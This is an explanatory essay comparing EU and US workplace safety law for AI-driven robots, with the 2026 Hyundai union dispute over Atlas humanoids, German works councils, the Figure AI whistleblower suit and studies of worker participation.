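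The main criticism comes from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which argues in Social Europe that moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach leaves systems such as AI-controlled forklift brakes without equivalent rules until the Commission acts. It imagines a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

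This overstates what workers have lost so far. The AI Act's requirements for machinery were due to take effect in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for all products of this kind, including those still in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the extra year of waiting comes from the postponement, not from the move to Section B. The Machinery Regulation will also apply in the meantime. An autonomous forklift, for example, will have to work in an enclosed zone or detect people nearby, and sometimes do both. The ETUC is right, though, that the Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

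A stronger reason to worry is that the Commission may be late. Under the old arrangement, the requirements would have started to apply to machinery automatically. Now they need new legislation, and even weak legislation could satisfy the instruction to "reflect" the AI Act. Manufacturers may meanwhile use technical standards written for the AI Act, but the ETUC points out that standards can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

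Unions also object to a narrower definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The forklift's emergency braking clearly qualifies, but the humanoid's grip might not, because its purpose is to move boxes. The grip could still qualify under the other half of the definition, which covers components whose failure endangers people, but the supplier would probably dispute that.

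AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, objects in *The AI Omnibus* that machinery law was not designed for the full range of risks from AI, such as effects on work pace and the allocation of tasks. The AI Act still covers software that judges individual workers, but it may not cover a robot that delivers shelves to everyone at the same punishing rate. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to avoid "a machine-determined work rate", but a manufacturer can make the speed adjustable and the employer can then set it too high.

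In a reply to an EU advisory committee, the European Commission (2026) promised to maintain a high level of protection, including from AI's effects on workers and working conditions. EUROGIP seems right to conclude that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result depends on the delegated acts. Once the Commission publishes a draft of these acts, unions and manufacturers can compare it line by line with the AI Act.

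### The European employer's duties

A robot that meets every requirement in Annex III can still be dangerous in a warehouse with narrow aisles and blind corners. The employer's duties come mainly from Directive 89/391/EEC, a 1989 law on safety at work that each member state has written into its national law. *Artificial intelligence and robotisation in the EU* (Jarota, 2021) explains that employers must assess risks, inform and train workers, and adjust their precautions as circumstances change. A risk assessment from before the robots arrived is therefore not enough.

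The directive also requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology when planning to introduce it. Employers must listen to them before deciding, but can still go ahead if they object. They must train workers during working hours, at no cost to the workers, and again when equipment changes. They must also try to reduce monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. This duty applies when employers set a robot's pace, and the robot's manufacturer can't fulfil it for them.

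Workers must not be put at a disadvantage for taking appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger when they can't reach a supervisor, unless they act carelessly or negligently. This should protect a picker who stops a robot that is about to hit a colleague. It is less likely to protect one who stops a robot that is behaving oddly, since the danger may not be imminent. An employer who wants workers to act on early signs of trouble therefore has to promise them more protection than the law requires.

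Jarota argues that the EU needs a law specifically about robots and AI at work, partly because the 1989 directive and the 2006 machinery directive date from a different technological era. The Machinery Regulation addresses some of this criticism, but not his proposal that employers should have written procedures for how workers and robots communicate. A general duty to assess risks could already cover that, and it doesn't go out of date when a new kind of robot appears. But a small employer may not realise that this duty includes checking what an overnight software update has changed.

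### OSHA's approach

OSHA mainly regulates employers, and manufacturers don't need its approval to sell robots. Where no specific standard applies, inspectors can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

To enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that it could feasibly be reduced. The clause works well against a familiar danger, such as a robot arm swinging into an open walkway, but is harder to use against a new one. Before the first accident, an employer could plausibly say that nobody in the industry had recognised how a humanoid's new grip would handle boxes wrapped in plastic film.

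The clause can also apply to the pace of work. OSHA used it against Amazon over tasks that strained workers' bodies, and in December 2024 the company agreed to pay $145,000 and take measures to reduce such injuries across its warehouses.

General rules also cover many of the situations where robots have killed people. The lockout rule applies to servicing, including cleaning and clearing jams, when a machine could start unexpectedly. Employers must have written procedures, train workers in them and check them at least once a year. If someone has to switch a machine on to test a repair, workers must first move out of the machine's area. Following this requirement would have kept the employee who died watching a test in 2018 away from the robots.

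The rule exempts minor servicing that is a routine and integral part of production, if other measures protect workers effectively. An employer may be tempted to treat every small jam as exempt, because locking out a machine 30 times a shift is slow. In 2019, OSHA asked the public whether the rule needed to change for robots and for computerised controls that stop a machine without cutting its power.

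### The legal force of a standard

Technical standards are voluntary in both systems, but ignoring them can be expensive. In the EU, the Commission can make a European standard a harmonised standard for the Machinery Regulation by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another method but has to show that it meets those requirements. For some products, including devices that detect people, a manufacturer that doesn't follow a harmonised standard also needs an outside assessment.

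The presumption doesn't cover hazards that the standard leaves out. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a machine that meets all the requirements but turns out to be dangerous.

In the United States, OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and knew a feasible way to reduce it. A standard becomes binding if OSHA writes it into a rule or if parties agree to it in a contract. The international standard for balancing robots is unfinished, so European manufacturers do not yet have a harmonised standard for these robots to rely on, and American inspectors have less evidence of what the industry knows.

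### One robot, two warehouses

Suppose that in March 2027 a company introduces the same new model of mobile robot in two warehouses, one in Belgium and one in Ohio. The robots detect people with ordinary laser scanners, and staff in both warehouses often leave pallets at a blind corner.

| Stage | Belgium | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The manufacturer assesses the robot against Annex III and signs a declaration | OSHA doesn't assess it, though the risk of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful |
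| Before the first shift | The employer assesses the risks, consults workers and trains them | The employer must deal with recognised hazards and prepare for lockout, but has no general federal duty to write a risk assessment or consult |
| Remote restart | The supervisor must be able to see the robot's working area | No specific rule applies, so OSHA would have to rely on the general duty clause |
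| Software update | The robot logs new safety software, and the employer reviews its risk assessment | No OSHA rule requires a log, but the employer must deal with any new hazard it recognises |
| After an injury | Authorities can ask for the robot's records and order it off the market | OSHA can fine the employer, by up to $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025 |

The Belgian workers have more protection on paper before anyone gets hurt. The manufacturer has to consider the robot's design, the employer has to consider the building, and workers have a chance to mention the pallets. In Ohio, a careful employer might do all of this voluntarily, perhaps because its insurer insists, but a careless one could wait until a near miss made the hazard impossible to ignore.

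The American rules are more specific about the corner. OSHA requires employers to leave safe clearances where mechanical handling equipment turns, and to keep aisles free of obstructions that could create a hazard. An inspector who saw the pallets could cite the employer without proving anything about robots. In Belgium, the manufacturer must describe the kind of area where the robot can travel safely, but the employer still has to notice that the corner doesn't match the description.

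The Belgian employer would take on further duties if it altered the robot. Suppose its engineers raise the robot's speed beyond what the manufacturer planned, and the robot then needs an extra scanner, which requires changes to its safety controls. The Machinery Regulation calls this a substantial modification and treats the employer as the manufacturer of the affected machine, so the employer would have to assess the design and sign a new declaration. In Ohio, the same change would need no declaration, although the employer would remain responsible for any recognised hazard the change created.

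In both warehouses, the robot could start work without an inspector seeing the corner. No one has compared robot injuries under the two systems in a way that shows which works better. Researchers could start with companies that use the same robots on both continents, if those companies shared records of near misses and of the hours people spent near the machines.

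## What say do workers have over the robots they work with?

Employers usually decide whether to bring in robots, and most workers can at best expect to hear about the plan and comment on it. A few can delay a robot's introduction until the employer reaches an agreement with them. Individual workers can sometimes refuse to work near a robot, but only if the danger is serious. In 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter the company's plants without the union's agreement. It settled for higher pay, new hiring, and a promise that the company would share information and hold joint discussions.

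### Four powers and a stop button

| Power | What workers can do | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Learn what is coming in time to prepare | Go ahead without hearing their views |
| Being consulted | Object or suggest changes before the decision | Listen, then go ahead anyway |
| Agreeing or vetoing | Withhold consent until the plan changes | Negotiate, go to arbitration if the rules allow it, or drop the plan |
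| Refusing dangerous work | Stay away from a serious danger without losing their jobs | Keep the robot running, and perhaps send someone else |

EU safety law requires employers to inform and consult workers, but not to get their consent. Suppose a warehouse plans to run mobile robots past a blind corner. If the employer tells the packers, they can watch out for the robots. If it consults them, they can point out that pallets pile up at the corner. If they had a veto, they could insist on a lower speed before the robots start running.

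A stop button halts one robot for the moment but doesn't change its route or speed, even if a packer presses it at the same corner every morning. Workers still need the button in an emergency, because an agreement can't free a trapped hand. One person can also use the right to refuse dangerous work on the spot, but this removes the worker and leaves the robot running. In Ontario, Canada, an employer who wants to give the job to someone else while an inspector investigates a refusal must first tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

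### The Hyundai dispute

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would use the robots in its factories. On 22 January, Hyundai's union answered that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without a labour-management agreement, as Lee reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (2026). The union's reasons were mainly economic, so better safety features would not have addressed them. It argued that three workers covering one job around the clock cost about 300 million won a year (roughly 204,000 dollars), whereas a robot, once bought, needs only maintenance. It also feared that Hyundai was moving production to its new plant in the US state of Georgia.

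In June, 86.65 per cent of all Hyundai Motor union members voted to authorise a strike, according to Asia Today's *현대차 노조 파업권 쥐고 사측 압박… 고용안정·성과급 최대 쟁점*. Some English reports give 92 per cent, which is the share of votes cast. Stan (2026) wrote in *Hyundai robot strike* that the workers were demanding a veto over robots. But the union formally demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). An employer could meet that demand and still decide on its own which robots to use.

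The union also wanted a fixed monthly salary. Hyundai bases production workers' pay on their hours, so robots could lower their income without eliminating any jobs. ZDNet Korea's *현대차 노조, ‘완전월급제’ 카드 꺼냈다…아틀라스 도입 정조준* interprets the demand as protection against this loss of income.

Hyundai Motor workers began partial strikes in mid-July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) presented the strikes as a protest against Atlas. Hyundai denied this, saying the talks concerned pay, bonuses and the retirement age, not robots in Korean plants. *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Atlas would start work in Georgia in 2028 and that Hyundai would discuss any wider use with workers' representatives. It adds that under a South Korean labour law in force since 2026,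 business decisions that substantially change working conditions can become a subject for collective bargaining.

Hyundai's account fits the later stages of the dispute better. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) attributes the strikes to disagreements over bonuses, retirement and the treatment of dismissed union members. Robots were still relevant, because the union had put AI on its list of demands for the first time and Hyundai planned to extend Atlas from Georgia to other factories.

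### What the union got

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Hyundai agreed to raise monthly base pay by 100,000 won, pay large bonuses and hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. It also agreed to withdraw ten asset seizures it had sought over union activities, worth 21.37 billion won by the union's count (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*). The withdrawal matters for the union's future influence because the threat of such claims can make a union more cautious about striking.

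Hyundai and its South Korean union accepted that the company needed robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, to survive. Financial News reports that they agreed to share progress transparently, respond to changes jointly and pursue reforms to make manufacturing more competitive. They also agreed to discuss employment further when Hyundai rolls out new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

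None of the reported terms requires the union's consent before a robot arrives. The union therefore got information and something close to consultation, but not the veto it had claimed in January. "Transparently" is also vague about timing. Hyundai could share its progress while engineers are still choosing a robot, or after it has signed the contract, when workers have much less influence.

*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as closer to a trade between the speed of factory automation and job security. The 500 jobs support this reading because they are much easier to check than a promise of transparency.

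Members approved the deal on 31 August. Of the 31,166 who voted, 61.5 per cent were in favour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. Those in favour made up about 48 per cent of the whole membership. Members voted on a single package, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the terms on robots.

A union that can strike has influence even without a veto. Hyundai's workers struck for 60 hours in total, and industry estimates put the lost sales at 2.3 trillion won. Hyundai estimated more than 1 trillion, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. The union has accepted labour-saving changes before. It consented to a production method that Hyundai expected to need fewer workers, according to Woo and Kim in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*.

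Hyundai has continued to prepare for robots since the deal. In September, it opened a centre in Georgia to develop factory uses for them, according to 김's *정의선 취임 6년, 로봇 상용화 눈앞…현대차 주주가치는 얼마*. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026) reports that the group aims to introduce humanoids at future factories from 2032. At a conference in November, Hyundai's president, José Muñoz, said that people who want to keep working in the industry will have jobs, and that the Georgia plant was already hiring robot technicians, according to 세계일보's *현대차 ‘피지컬 AI’ 외부 고객 공략 본격화*. Workers can't enforce his assurance about jobs as they could a clause in a contract.

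The Korean union doesn't represent the workers in Georgia, who will be among the first to share a factory with Atlas. The union's agreement won't really be tested until Hyundai plans to put a humanoid on a Korean production line.

### German works councils

German law gives some employees a firmer say over robots, but not a general veto. Staff at a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which represents almost everyone there, whether or not they belong to a union. The council's powers under the Works Constitution Act depend on which aspect of a robot is at issue.

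Suppose a German warehouse operator plans to use mobile robots with cameras that can record how fast each picker works. The employer must inform the works council early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has explicitly extended this duty to plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess the AI.

The employer also needs the council's consent for equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The council has a similar say over safety measures when the law leaves the employer a choice, such as between slowing the robots down and giving them separate lanes. If the two sides can't agree on these matters, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and an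 impartial chair makes a binding decision.

A works council can't forbid an employer to buy robots. If the robots would fundamentally change how people work, a company with more than 20 employees must negotiate the change with the council. If the talks fail, the company can still go ahead, though the council can force it to compensate people who would lose out. Works councils also can't call strikes, which is a job for unions. A council may therefore have more power over a robot's camera than over whether the robot does a picker's job.

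Many German workers don't have even this much say, because fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a works council. The share of employees covered is much higher, since large companies are more likely to have one.

### Without a union

In the United States, an employer without a union can usually introduce robots without asking its workers, though they still have some legal protection if they object together. In January 1959, seven employees who had no union walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore after the furnace broke down, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962) that the firings were illegal.

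American labor law can protect packers who jointly protest about robots at a blind corner, but not supervisors or independent contractors. It doesn't require the employer to fix the problem. It also bars companies from dominating a workers' body that deals with them over working conditions, so an employer has to be careful when setting up a committee to discuss such problems.

### Refusing dangerous work

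In 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool plant in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about six metres above the floor to catch parts falling from overhead conveyors. Less than two weeks later, two of his colleagues refused an order to work on the screen. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of their shift and reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers in this position.

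The rule protects workers only if they refuse the work in good faith and a reasonable person would agree that there was a real danger of death or serious injury. There must also be too little time to deal with the danger through an inspection, and the worker must, if possible, have asked the employer to correct it. Even then, the rule doesn't guarantee pay for the hours not worked. A worker whose employer retaliates has 30 days to complain, and only the government can take the employer to court under this rule.

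Workers can't make much use of the right to refuse if they don't know what has changed about the robots they work with. In the invented warehouse, a humanoid fumbled a box on Monday and dropped another on a picker on Tuesday. If she had refused on Monday afternoon to crouch below the robot, her employer could have replied that it had worked above her for months without dropping anything. Her case would have been much stronger if she had known that nobody had tested its new grip on boxes wrapped in plastic film.

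### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Sometimes the people who know most about a robot's dangers work for its manufacturer. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that it fired him that September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints.

According to a former Figure employee's complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. No trial has tested either account.

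The case may not settle how dangerous the robots were. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, even if they are wrong. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robots were unsafe. He could also lose because the company had another reason to fire him, even if his warnings were correct.

A law against retaliation can compensate an engineer who loses his job, but executives can still ignore his warnings. The law also does little for the customer's workers if they never hear about those warnings. An employer buying a humanoid could ask for its impact test results and share them with the people who will work beside it.

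### Does participation help?

There is some evidence that involving workers in changes improves safety and output, but most of it doesn't come from workplaces with robots.

*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), by Lester Coch and John French, describes the classic experiment on giving workers a say in changes to their jobs. At a pyjama factory in Virginia, managers explained the change to one group without involving it. Another group sent representatives to help plan the change, and in two smaller groups everyone took part. Output hardly recovered in the group with no say, and 17 per cent of its workers quit within 40 days. In the groups where everyone took part, nobody quit and output rose to about 14 per cent above its earlier level.

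These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups had between 7 and 18 members and did different jobs. The 17 per cent in the group with no say was three people. A later experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory found no gain in output from participation.

Larger studies find smaller effects. *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer, examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation on the boards of companies with at least 150 employees. It compares how these companies and smaller ones changed. Representation had no effect on how many people quit, slightly raised productivity and had at most small benefits for job quality. The paper's interviews and surveys suggest that representation mainly helped workers and employers share information and did not give workers much more power.

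*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl, compared injury rates in British factories. Factories with joint safety committees whose worker members were all appointed by unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than factories where managers alone decided on safety. However, companies that set up such committees may also have been more careful in other ways.

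*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. This suggests that representatives don't generally keep robots out, though it doesn't prove that they encourage them.

Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019) that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more of it. One explanation is that worker representatives judge a machine partly by whether it takes over work that hurts people.

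None of these studies shows whether participation prevents robot accidents. A company introducing the same robot in 40 warehouses could find out by letting pickers help choose the robots' routes and speeds in 20 randomly chosen warehouses. It could then compare injuries, hard stops and output per hour worked near the robots between the two groups.

### Should workers have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that workers bear risks from which their employer profits. For example, a robot may save the company money but make a corner more dangerous for the packers who work there. Consultation lets the packers describe the danger, but an employer under pressure to start on time can still change nothing. With a veto, they can block the robot until the employer fixes the corner.

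A union can stop production because the factory needs its members, so each job that robots take over weakens the threat of a strike. Asia Economy's *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike* asks in its headline whether the union will still be able to strike in ten years. If it won't, workers have good reason to seek a binding agreement before the robots arrive.

A company that can't introduce robots may lose business to competitors that can, and its workers may then lose their jobs anyway. Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) contrasts Tesla's Optimus, already on a production line, with an Atlas that can't get into Hyundai's plant. The contrast is weaker evidence of this risk than it seems, because Hyundai didn't plan to use Atlas even in Georgia until 2028. Nobody has yet shown that Atlas would save money after the costs of buying and maintaining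 it and changing the production line. But a veto in one country can also encourage a company to build its robotic factories in another, where the union has no influence.

Delaying the introduction of robots can also lead to more injuries. In the US study of workplaces between 2005 and 2011, an increase in robots was associated with fewer injuries. If the robots caused that whole difference, delaying a similar increase by two years at a factory with 1,000 workers would mean about 24 more injuries. Workers in dangerous jobs have a reason to accept such robots, but a majority with safer jobs could outvote them and delay the robots to get a better bonus. Temporary staff and outside maintenance crews may have no vote at all.

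These objections are strong against a veto over whether a company may use robots, but weaker against a veto over how robots operate near people, including their speed, routes and what they record. With the second kind of veto, the employer could still automate, and the packers would decide on matters they often understand better than the people who bought the robots. A union worried about jobs could bargain separately for hiring and guaranteed pay, as Hyundai's did.

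A narrower veto would still need a deadline, since either side could gain by stalling. Germany's conciliation committees are one model, because an impartial chair can break a deadlock. The chair would need access to the robot's test results and time to see the aisle where it would run. While the committee was deciding, the employer could use the robot behind a barrier, so that a dispute over its speed near people didn't keep another worker in a dangerous job it could do.
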